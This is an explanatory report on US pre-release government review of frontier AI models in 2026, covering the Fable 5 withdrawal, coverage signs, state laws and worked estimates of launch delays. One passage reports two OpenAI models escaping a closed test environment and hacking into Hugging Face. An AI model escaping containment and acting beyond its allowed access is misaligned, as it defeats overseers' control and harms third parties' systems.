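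In its prospectus for going public, Anthropic described the June restrictions and warned investors that similar government actions could occur again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic said such measures could significantly harm its reputation with customers and others, whatever the outcome. The report gives no figure for sales lost in June. It includes a separate warning about "material revenue losses", but this is not an estimate of what the shutdown cost. That warning follows the account of earlier events, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

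Anthropic's revenue doesn't show the cost of the shutdown either. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If the two figures use the same accounting, revenue more than doubled from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, which contained nearly the whole shutdown.

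Growth then slowed sharply. The shutdown may have contributed, if customers lost confidence in June and took their business elsewhere over the summer. Mowshowitz gives other explanations, including Fable 5's data-retention rule, disappointment with several Opus models, a strong competitor in OpenAI's Astra and perhaps a seasonal lull. These are one commentator's judgments, but they are enough to show that a quarterly total can't isolate the effect of the 19-day shutdown.

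Anthropic's direct loss was probably modest, because a customer that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 kept paying Anthropic, at half the price for each input token. Anthropic lost all of the revenue only when the customer left for another developer or stopped the work. Even an exact figure for Anthropic's lost sales would therefore be a poor measure of the effect on customers, who may have paid less in those weeks and got worse results.

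FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage to Anthropic's planned stock market listing. After the controls ended, its median forecast for the company's value 90 days after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion, while its pessimistic case rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion. In that model, the restrictions mainly lowered the pessimistic case. The forecast concerns shareholders and doesn't measure what happened to anyone's product.

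### A late model and a withdrawn one

The firm in the earlier example sells customer-service software to online retailers and hopes a better model will let it automate refunds. If it was waiting for GPT-5.6 in June, its upgrade came 13 days later than it could have. In the meantime, its staff went on handling refunds and its old product kept running. The firm might have been embarrassed if it had promised clients a date, and it might lose a sale, but it could explain the delay before anyone noticed a fault.

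Now suppose the firm had already put Fable 5 in charge of refunds. On Friday evening, requests to the model start to fail. Someone has to decide whether to switch refunds off or send them to Opus 4.8, which the firm may never have trusted to handle them. The staff who used to process refunds may have moved to other jobs. The retailers, who have never heard of the Commerce Department's directive, will blame the firm.

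The law firm Greenberg Traurig said affected customers needed to find every place where their systems called the suspended models, redirect those calls, and record which substitute did the work. Finding every call is hard in a large company, where several teams may have connected to a model without telling each other, or may have bought software that uses one. If someone later questions an answer, the company will need the record to know which model gave it.

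Fable 5's safeguards already sent some requests to Opus 4.8, so a well-built product had to be able to handle answers from both models. This was the one advantage Fable 5 customers had, but it was a weak test of Opus 4.8, which had mostly received requests that looked dangerous rather than the difficult everyday work for which customers had bought Fable 5.

Long jobs were a bigger problem. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 for "days-long" tasks that earlier models couldn't sustain, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that keeps its older announcements. A customer who started such a task on Thursday could have lost the model on Friday, before the task was finished. By Anthropic's description, Opus 4.8 was not an adequate replacement.

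When a model is withdrawn, a business also has to switch to a substitute at once, then decide whether to switch back when the model returns. Going back to Fable 5 in July meant testing the new classifier, accepting more interruptions in coding work, and risking that officials would intervene again. Some businesses may sensibly have stayed on Opus 4.8 or gone to a competitor. When a model is released late, a business has to switch only once, to a model it already wanted to use.

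For these reasons, a day without a model they already use will usually hurt customers more than a day's delay to a new one. The exception is a business that has spent money because it expected a model by a certain date, for instance by hiring staff or booking advertising for a launch. A two-week delay may hurt that business more than a weekend spent switching models.

The June withdrawal was also mild because it came so soon after launch. A firm that needs six weeks to test a model would still have been running its old product on the third day. The customers most at risk were those that had adopted Fable 5 quickly, including any that had tried it before launch and were ready to switch on the first day. If officials had sent the same letter in September, many more businesses would have finished testing and built on the model, and some might have retired the systems it replaced.

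### Two cases from before the framework

Both holds came before officials finished the voluntary framework in August, so neither took place under its 30-day review. OpenAI described its preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The lengths of the holds, 13 and 19 days, are therefore not a reliable guide to how long a review will normally take under the framework.

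Two cases are also too few to estimate how often officials will delay or withdraw a model. These two weren't independent either, because the same officials were dealing with both companies in the same fortnight and were worried about the same kind of hacking ability.

Older models stayed available both times, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps one as a fallback. But officials were worried about abilities they thought were new. If they came to believe that an older model had the same dangerous ability, they would have the same reason to restrict it. Anthropic's defence in June was that older models could do what the Amazon report described. Officials accepted a fix to Fable 5, but they could have concluded that Opus 4.8 should be restricted too.

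There may have been other holds that nobody outside the companies knows about. These two became public because one model was already on sale and OpenAI chose to announce the other.

The framework's review takes place before release, so it offers little protection against a withdrawal like the one in June, which began with a discovery made after launch. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale could give officials a reason to ask for a repair while the model stays online. It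 would help customers only if officials agreed to use it, and in June it was still a proposal from the companies whose models those officials would be judging.

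## Working out whether a model or product falls under review

Only officials and the developer can know for certain whether a model is a covered frontier model, and the developer has to ask officials to find out. A business that uses the model can still make a reasonable guess from what developers publish and how officials treated earlier models.

### How a model becomes covered

When a developer asks whether its model is covered, the director of the NSA decides by comparing the model's result on a classified hacking benchmark with a classified threshold. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no provision for telling customers.

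Public hacking benchmarks typically give a model practice targets, such as a program with a known flaw, and count how many it breaks into. The government's benchmark may work similarly, but its tasks and scoring are secret. Those details matter because a model's score depends on how it is tested. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that solves 50 on its first try might solve 70 if the testers gave it better tools and ten attempts at each task. With its safeguards on, it might refuse nearly all of them. The order doesn't specify which of these scores counts. CAISI often tests models with safeguards reduced or removed, and if the NSA does the same, strong filters won't keep a model below the threshold.

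The threshold may also move. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current models, a model just above the threshold in August could be below it by the following summer.

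The best public clue suggests a fixed threshold instead. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting, cites a White House official as saying that open models would come under the framework once they match Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The comment is second-hand and concerns open models, but officials have no obvious reason to use a different threshold for closed ones. If the threshold stays there, cheap models will eventually reach it too, as they catch up with the flagships of 2026.

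Developers don't have much more information. In September a source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies that had seen the finished framework were working largely from memory, because the White House hadn't let them photograph or scan it. If a developer's sales representative can't say whether the next model will be covered, they may simply not know.

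### State laws use numbers that outsiders can check

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models, but these laws define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. Under California's SB 53, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer is one whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only when both conditions hold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

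The count of training operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which take place after a model's first long training run. If the first run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the later training took 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which puts the model over the threshold even though neither stage would have crossed it alone.

New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's answers. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's language, which Illinois also matches. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but lets developers argue that their model is less capable than the best ones.

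Outsiders can apply these tests roughly, because large developers' revenue is often public and research groups estimate training computation. But the tests are poor measures of danger. Maldonado notes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then. A developer that trains efficiently can also reach the same abilities without crossing the threshold.

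A public numerical threshold could still help if officials used it to tell developers which models to submit and kept the decisive tests secret. De Mooy (2026) proposes this for the federal review in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She points out that export rules have long included public limits for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The June order has no such public threshold.

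The three state laws also affect a launch differently, because none of them gives officials a period to examine the model before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California requires a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a report covering such things as the model's release date and intended uses. The developer can publish that report on launch day.

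A model can therefore be a frontier model in California without being covered by the federal order, for instance if it took enormous computation to train but is mediocre at hacking. The reverse is possible too.

### Updates and smaller versions

The order has no exemption for minor updates and doesn't set how much a model must change before it needs a new review. Version numbers are a poor guide. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5, even though the version number barely changed. De Mooy adds that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change what a model can do with little extra computation. A reasonable guess is that an update that makes a model clearly better at coding or hacking will get its own review, while one that fixes bugs or lowers the price won't.

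It is unclear who decides whether a change is large enough. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* discusses a reportedly leaked text of the June export control letter, according to which the controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name and not to successors or equivalents. Read literally, the letter would have let Anthropic release a slightly altered model under a new name, though any developer that tried this could have expected the government to send a second letter.

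A smaller or cheaper version of a covered model is not automatically exempt, because the order concerns a model's ability, not its size or price. Maldonado describes how developers can shrink a model by distilling it, removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely, and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The best evidence of how officials treat such models is the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 in June, which included the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna as well as the flagship.

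A cheap model planned for launch alongside a covered flagship will probably share its release date, while one that arrives months later and scores well below the flagship on public coding and hacking tests will probably go straight on sale. Outsiders don't know whether officials had concerns about Terra and Luna themselves or OpenAI chose to release the family together. If it was OpenAI's choice, another developer might be able to release its small models first.

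### Products built on someone else's model

An application that uses a covered model through an API isn't a model, and the order doesn't call for its maker to submit it. The customer-service firm in the earlier example can launch its refund feature without contacting the government, though the launch will still be late if the model is late. It's less clear what happens to a company that sells, say, automated break-in testing, because officials worried about hacking might ask the model's developer to limit what the company can do with it.

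An insurer that fine-tunes a released model on its own claims letters almost certainly doesn't need to ask for a determination, because the framework is for developers that plan to release models. If the model's developer hosts the fine-tuned copy, however, a restriction on the original model would probably take the copy offline too. A company that fine-tunes a strong model specifically for hacking and sells the result may need a determination, since officials might well regard that company as a developer.

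Some state laws treat customers who modify AI systems as developers. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* cites Colorado's SB 205, which extends duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system. That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, so a business that falls under it can't infer anything about the federal review.

Developers also add tools and agent products to models they have already released. An agent product lets a model take many actions in a row, such as browsing websites and running code. Because the order designates models, a new product on an unchanged model probably doesn't need its own review. De Mooy considers this a blind spot, since much of the risk depends on which tools and data an agent can reach and which other models it can call. In the benchmark example above, better tools and extra attempts helped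 the same model go from 50 tasks to 70. It is unknown whether officials would reopen a finished review because of a new tool. An agent product that needs a new model will have to wait for that model.

### Open, foreign and unreleased models

Open (or open-weight) models were outside the framework in August. The framework would focus on top-tier products from US developers, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, Axios reported.

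The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models, and the official who spoke to WIRED expected this within months. According to that account, some officials worried that customers would avoid open models if only closed ones could get official recognition, and that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow development. A business should expect today's open models to stay outside the review, but plan for the possibility that a future one as capable as Mythos will have to go through it. Copies it has already downloaded will keep working either way. It is unclear how officials would handle an open model that fails their tests, because a developer can't recall it after release.

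The June order refers to "AI developers" without mentioning nationality, so a European company with a closed model could presumably volunteer. But press accounts describe the framework as one for American models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, referring to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

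Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. They could add the developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence, or make American companies that host the models liable for security breaches. They could also issue an official warning against using the models. A business that depends on a Chinese model is therefore unlikely to face a US review before launch, but could lose the right to use a model already in its products. It isn't known which measures, if any, the government will choose.

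Models that a developer keeps in-house appear to fall outside the framework. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, reads the framework as covering only models that a developer plans to release externally. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. It wants developers to disclose a model as soon as it equals or beats the company's best.

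An incident in July supports the institute's concern about waiting until release. Two advanced OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, The Daily Signal reported, citing Hugging Face's analysis. The order mentions models "under development", but it is unclear whether officials can test them at that stage. Earlier testing might leave less to examine just before launch, which would help businesses waiting for the model.

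### Judging coverage from public signs

Most of the useful evidence appears on launch day, too late for planning. A business that wants to know about the next model should start with the current one and then revise its guess as news arrives:

1. Check who makes the model and how they distribute it. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. If the model is open, foreign or from a less advanced developer, a federal review is unlikely for now.
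2. Read the hacking results in the developer's safety document, along with its own risk classification. OpenAI's Astra, released by early September, was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios. The successor to a model like that is a strong candidate for review. Where Mythos or GPT-5.6 took the same public test, compare the scores.
3. Look at the safeguards that came with the launch. If the developer filters hacking requests or checks the identity of security researchers, it considers the model's hacking ability serious.
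4. Look for a limited preview or a version that only approved organisations can use, and read the stated reason. OpenAI's June announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, said that the limited preview was at the government's request and that the company had told officials who was taking part. A preview that a developer runs to collect feedback is much weaker evidence.
5. Find out whether officials tested, delayed or withdrew the previous version.

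A model's hacking results and how officials treated its previous version matter most. If the model scores at least as well as Mythos or GPT-5.6 and officials intervened in its predecessor's release, a business should plan for a review even if the developer hasn't mentioned one. Safeguards are weaker evidence, because developers also use them to block requests about biology or to stop competitors from copying a model.

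A business that uses Claude Fable 5.2 can use this procedure to judge whether to expect a review of the model's successor. Its developer, Anthropic, is American and does not release the weights. The official who spoke to WIRED defined frontier ability by comparison with Mythos-class models, and Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. Officials forced an earlier version, Fable 5, offline in June.

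The business should therefore plan on the successor being covered. Fable 5.2 was probably covered too, although no public record confirms that the NSA director designated it or Mythos 5.2. Fable's filters are a weak reason to expect an exemption. The America First Policy Institute describes Fable as Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, but the June controls applied to both.

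There is weaker evidence that a cheaper Claude model launched on its own would be reviewed. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout the June shutdown, even though Anthropic's tests showed it could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A business could reasonably plan for such a model to be released without review, provided it isn't as good at hacking as Mythos.

### How the signs can mislead

Officials assess what a model can do, including hacking skills that a particular business will never use. A business that judges a model only by its own use can easily misjudge whether it falls under review. A publisher that wants better summaries, for example, may see no reason why the NSA would care about the next model it uses. Coding and hacking skills also overlap, since a model that can understand and repair a large program has much of what it needs to find security flaws in one. Better coding scores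 are therefore worth watching even for a business that doesn't write software.

In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, George Ng of the content-moderation company GGWP expects little practical effect on common uses such as document review, because companies already have capable models for them. He may be right that a delay would do little harm, but that doesn't make a delay less likely.

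A developer can restrict access to a model for reasons unrelated to the order, so a restricted launch does not prove that a model is under federal review. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April, before the order existed. TechTarget reports that on the day Trump signed it, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries but continued to withhold a wider release until it had stronger safeguards.

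News that an intelligence agency has a model is similarly ambiguous. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying the agency wants access to every model. The article notes that "access" could mean using a model as any customer would, running it on government systems or using it in security tests of classified networks. The NSA is a large user of AI and also decides which models are covered.

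The developers' own risk levels aren't interchangeable, and none of them is the NSA's threshold. A developer that tests its models less thoroughly or publishes less will also show fewer signs, so it may look less likely to face a review than a more open competitor.

A review can also go unnoticed. If officials finish while the developer is still running its own tests, customers may see an ordinary launch and conclude that the model wasn't covered. Businesses can't easily correct this mistake, because the government publishes no list of covered models. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments too. She wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Without figures like these, businesses have to judge coverage mainly from the two public cases in June.

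A model below the threshold could still be held, because officials could apply export controls, as they did with Fable 5, to a model the NSA has never designated.

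## Estimating how long a model will be held

Government review could delay a model by much less or much more than 30 days, so a business that just adds 30 days to the developer's launch date may plan for the wrong date. The 30 days are a maximum for one stage, and the developer may have other work to finish during that stage anyway, but the later stages have no limit.

The useful figure for a customer is the added delay, which is how many days later it gets the model because of government involvement. A 30-day review can add no delay, while a review that finds a serious fault on its fourth day can add weeks.

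### The parts of the wait

Government access is the only part with a stated maximum, and officials may not need all that time. SecureBio, a private group, produced its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Official tests of hacking ability may well take longer, but no agency has published how long they take.

If testers find a fault, the developer has to fix it and someone has to test the fix. This can be quick. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's summary of the company's own account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the repair and SecureBio's second round of tests took two weeks. Anthropic needed 19 days to repair Fable 5 and negotiate its return.

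The partner phase is the hardest part to predict. The White House order gives it two purposes, "secure innovation" and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. If it mainly exists to let banks and utilities find and patch their own weaknesses before attackers get the same model, it could last as long as the patching, which might take months, and good test results wouldn't shorten it. The developer will want a short phase because it loses sales while access is restricted. GPT-5.6's restricted period lasted about two weeks, but that case is a weak guide because, as Quartz (2026) noted, the government-curated access list went beyond what the June order provided for.

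The staged rollout comes last, and developers often choose it for their own reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a limited set of organisations got it first. Subscribers, API customers and users of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms were to follow "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Business customers also had to wait for their own administrators to enable the model, which was off by default.

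Some customers can get access to a new model before they can use the capabilities they need. At launch, GPT-6 Astra refused advanced security tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen those safeguards for defenders in the following weeks. A law firm could start using Astra as soon as it had access, but a company that tests its clients' networks might have had to wait longer before the model was useful.

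### When a review adds nothing

Suppose a developer has 20 days of its own final testing left, followed by a 14-day preview for selected customers and a 5-day rollout. Without a government review, ordinary customers would get the model after 39 days. The table shows two ways a review could change that timeline. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | No review | Review runs alongside the developer's tests | Review starts after those tests and finds a fault |
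|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's final tests | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Government access | None | 30 days, 20 of them during the tests | 30 days |
| Fix and retest | None | None | 14 days |
| Partner phase or preview | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Staged rollout | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total wait | 39 days | 49 days | 83 days |
| Added delay | None | 10 days | 44 days |

Officials have the model for 30 days in both cases, but the added delay is 10 days in the middle case and 44 in the other. If officials in the middle case finished within 20 days, their review would add no delay. The partner phase adds no delay in either case because the developer had already planned a 14-day preview. If officials asked for a six-week partner phase, that would add another 28 days.

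The leaked terms of the August framework make overlap less likely, because they call for a nearly launch-ready model and may keep the developer's staff from using it during the review. The developer can still write documentation, set prices and prepare servers. If it is short of computing power, it might need those weeks to install enough for the launch.

A customer can ask the developer's sales staff whether the announced date already allows for outside testing. If it does, adding 30 days to it would count the same wait twice. The staff may not be free to answer, but they can often say whether the date is firm.

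### What the order leaves open

The order's 30-day window runs backwards from the planned start of the partner phase, so it can't be counted forward from a particular event. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 March and then delays until 15 March for its own reasons, officials might keep the model for another two weeks or treat their time as used up. The published text supports either reading.

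There's also no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a developer could ask in January and still be waiting in February, before the 30 days have begun. Careful developers will presumably ask while the model is still in training. But the model may get better at hacking in the last weeks, and officials might then want to look again.

It is also unclear whether the 30-day count can be paused or restarted. If a developer repairs its model on day 25 of a government review, officials could finish in the remaining five days, pause the count during the repair, or restart the 30 days. Restarting would allow the review to take 55 days before the partner phase began.

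The order also doesn't specify what happens after an adverse finding, as TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* points out. Officials might ask for a fix, which could take a day, or a restricted launch, which can last as long as they and the developer want. Anyone estimating a release date therefore needs to allow for a small chance of a very long delay, even if most reviews finish quickly.

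### What developers have disclosed since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented launch since officials finished the framework, and it shows how hard it is to tell how much of a delay is due to the government. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the top level on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the planned delay. Both sides described the delay as OpenAI's decision.

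By 1 September OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to work on safeguards and doesn't mention government testing. The *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published at the launch two days later doesn't mention it either. In August OpenAI had promised tests by government agencies, but neither document gives a start date, an end date or a result.

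The first customers got Astra 27 days after the August announcement. If officials began testing after that announcement, they had at most 27 days, close to the full window. But they could have needed only three days, or started in July. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards throughout August, so the review may have added no delay.

Some of OpenAI's other delays will affect later models. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Customers may get those versions later as a result, even if the government doesn't hold them.

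It isn't clear whether US officials tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 before release, or how long any tests took. Release dates give some indirect evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after customers first got GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, roughly ten weeks after Fable 5.1, which was on sale by early September. A 90-day hold would have been longer than either gap. This makes a long hold unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, because developers work on several versions at once. Customers could easily have missed a shorter delay. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra might have arrived after 60 days instead of 75 without a review.

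Developers could fix much of this by publishing the dates when officials received a model and finished reviewing it. SecureBio published its exact dates, and it's hard to see how doing the same for a government review would help an attacker.

### American tests before British ones

In September, City AM reported a request that US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does. AISI is a British government research body that examines frontier models, often before release. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's evaluations of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The card was published on launch day, so AISI must have done that work by then.

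Whether such a request affects customers depends on how developers carry it out. Suppose US agencies need 30 days and AISI needs 14. If both test at the same time, the developer has all the results after 30 days. If AISI has to wait for the US agencies to finish, and the developer waits for AISI, it takes 44 days. If the US agencies only have to start first, AISI can start a day later and the developer still has all the results after 30 days.

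A developer could also launch without waiting for the British results. This seems the most likely outcome when time is short, because AISI has no power to delay an American company's release. Customers would get the model on time, but a fault that AISI would have found in October might surface in December, after businesses have built products on the model.

The request could also affect testing during development. According to BrainAI Pro's summary, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week from May 2025, using tools that the public didn't have. Under a strict rule that Americans go first, AISI might have to pause this weekly work until US officials had seen each new version, and the developer would get fewer early warnings.

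Readers can't tell from reports published after a launch which country tested a model first. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and about three months after GPT-6 Astra's. The report covers whether the models could break into a realistic company network that had no planted way in. AISI may have had either model long before the report appeared.

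### What older review systems suggest

The AI review has almost no public record. Three other systems that do have one show how a fixed period works in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how many days an AI model will be held.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can end the wait early or extend it by making a "second request" for documents. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have complied, which often means months. Companies sometimes withdraw and refile their notification to give officials another 30 days and avoid a second request. Only about 2% of filings in recent years have led to one, so most deals clear within the first period, though a few take most of a year.

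An AI review might follow the same pattern, with many short waits and a few very long ones. Serious questions should come up more often than the 2% figure for mergers suggests, though, because merger filings include thousands of deals that worry nobody, while the AI framework is meant for the few models that worry officials. The merger waiting period is also legally binding, and once it ends, the companies can complete the deal unless the government gets a court to stop them. A developer has no comparable assurance on day 31, even though the law lets it release the model.

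A review can take much longer than its official target if the clock stops while the regulator waits for information. For medical devices similar to ones already on the market, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within 90 days, but it doesn't count the time a company spends answering its questions, which can be up to 180 days. If the FDA reviews a device for 60 days, waits 120 days for an answer and decides 30 days later, it has met its 90-day target even though the company has waited 210 days.

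Ariel Stern's 2017 study of high-risk devices found that the first product of a kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, about 7.2 months more. Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. By analogy, the first model with a new level of hacking ability may wait longer than its successors, and a public version of the August framework might shorten reviews more than extra testers would.

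The figures in months don't apply to AI. The FDA must approve these devices before anyone can sell them, often on the basis of long clinical trials, while a frontier model may have a successor within ten weeks. Even the direction of Stern's result might not hold for AI. FDA staff can reuse what they learned from the first heart valve when they review the second, but AI officials may find that each new model is good at something their old tests didn't measure.

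The review of encryption exports is the closest comparison in subject. Before selling some encryption products abroad, a company must ask the Commerce Department to classify them. The NSA has a role in this process too. For many of these products, the company can start shipping 30 days after filing even if it has heard nothing, so it can plan around that figure. Days on which the department has put the request on hold don't count toward the 30.

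But the encryption rules are public and detailed enough that companies can classify many ordinary products themselves. They also apply only to exports, so an American customer can usually buy the product while its maker waits, whereas a hold on an AI model usually affects American customers too. Under the June order, a lack of response counts as neither approval nor objection, so a developer that hears nothing for 30 days has to guess whether officials are satisfied.

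### From probabilities to a date

A business can still assign probabilities to how long a model will be held. The probabilities below are invented to show the method and are not a forecast.

| Invented outcome | Added delay | Probability | Chance of a delay no longer than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold, or a review that overlaps fully with other work | 0 days | 50% | 50% |
| A short restricted preview | 14 days | 30% | 80% |
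| A full 30-day review, then a two-week fix and retest | 44 days | 15% | 95% |
| The same, followed by a long partner phase | 90 days | 5% | 100% |

The range of 14 to 90 days is wide but plausible. While officials were drafting the order, proposals for the government's access period alone ranged from the 14 days that some in the industry wanted to the 90 days in the draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

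The mean delay is each delay multiplied by its probability, added together:

0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 14 + 0.15 × 44 + 0.05 × 90 = 15.3 days

A business that used that figure and allowed 16 days would be on time in 80% of cases, the same as if it had allowed 14, because none of the possible delays falls between 14 and 44 days. To be on time in at least 90% of cases, it has to allow 44 days, almost three times the mean. The mean is the right figure for purposes such as budgeting for many launches over several years, but it can be badly misleading for a single promise to a client.

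The customer-service firm from the earlier example needs six weeks to test a new model. If the developer announces a launch date of 1 March 2027 and nothing goes wrong, the firm can offer its refund feature on 12 April. If it wants to keep its promise nine times out of ten, it should assume the model arrives on 14 April and promise the feature for 26 May. That date allows only for delay from the government's review. The developer can also be late for its own reasons, and the firm's tests can overrun.

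The estimate should change during the wait. If 1 March passes without the model's release and the developer confirms that a government hold is the reason, the no-hold outcome is no longer possible. Dividing the other probabilities by their total of 50% gives a 60% chance of a 14-day delay, 30% of a 44-day delay and 10% of a 90-day delay. The mean delay rises to 30.6 days.

If 14 days then pass with no release, only the two longest outcomes remain, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The mean total delay is now 55.5 days, so the firm should expect to wait about six more weeks. With these probabilities, two weeks without a release is a reason to expect a longer wait, although people who have waited that long tend to feel that the end must be close.

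### Revising the figures after each release

The probabilities should also change as new models come out, but a single launch shouldn't change them much. One simple method is to decide how many past launches the starting guess is worth. Suppose the business treats its guess as worth 20 launches: 10 with no hold, 6 with a 14-day delay, 3 with 44 days and 1 with 90. After each real launch, it adds one to the matching group, then divides each group's count by the new total to get the updated probabilities.

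| What happens next | No hold | 14 days | 44 days | 90 days | Mean delay | Allowance for a 90% plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 15.3 days | 44 days |
| One launch with no hold | 52.4% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 14.6 days | 44 days |
| One launch delayed by 44 days | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 16.7 days | 44 days |
| Two launches delayed by 90 days | 45.5% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.1 days | 90 days |
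| Twenty launches with no hold | 75% | 15% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.7 days | 14 days |

The 90% allowance falls from 44 days to 14 only after twenty launches in a row without a hold, but two long holds are enough to raise it to 90. If each of the three leading developers releases a major version about every ten weeks, twenty launches will take more than a year. A business with less confidence in its starting guess could give it the weight of 10 launches. Ten launches without a hold would then be enough to lower the allowance, and a single 90-day hold to raise it.

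The figures depend on accurate records, so the business should write down the date it expects access before each launch, then add the date it got access and any reason the developer gave for a delay. Otherwise it will tend to remember the famous holds and forget the ordinary launches. Many entries will be uncertain. For example, GPT-6 Astra arrived weeks late by OpenAI's account, but apparently because of the company's own work, so it probably belongs in the no-hold group. If the business cares only about when models arrive, it can count all delays together, regardless of who caused them.

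A flagship launch from the same developer is better evidence than the launch of a cheap model from another, so a business with enough entries could keep separate figures for each. Launches close together may also share a cause, as the two June holds did, so they shouldn't count as fully independent cases.

A change in the rules matters more to the estimate than any one launch. The government's AI task force could change the review by February 2027, and Congress could set a statutory deadline. If new rules let developers release a model once 30 days have passed without an objection, a business should immediately lower the probabilities of the two longest delays. It should raise those probabilities if the rules let officials pause the countdown.

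## Working out what a delay costs a business

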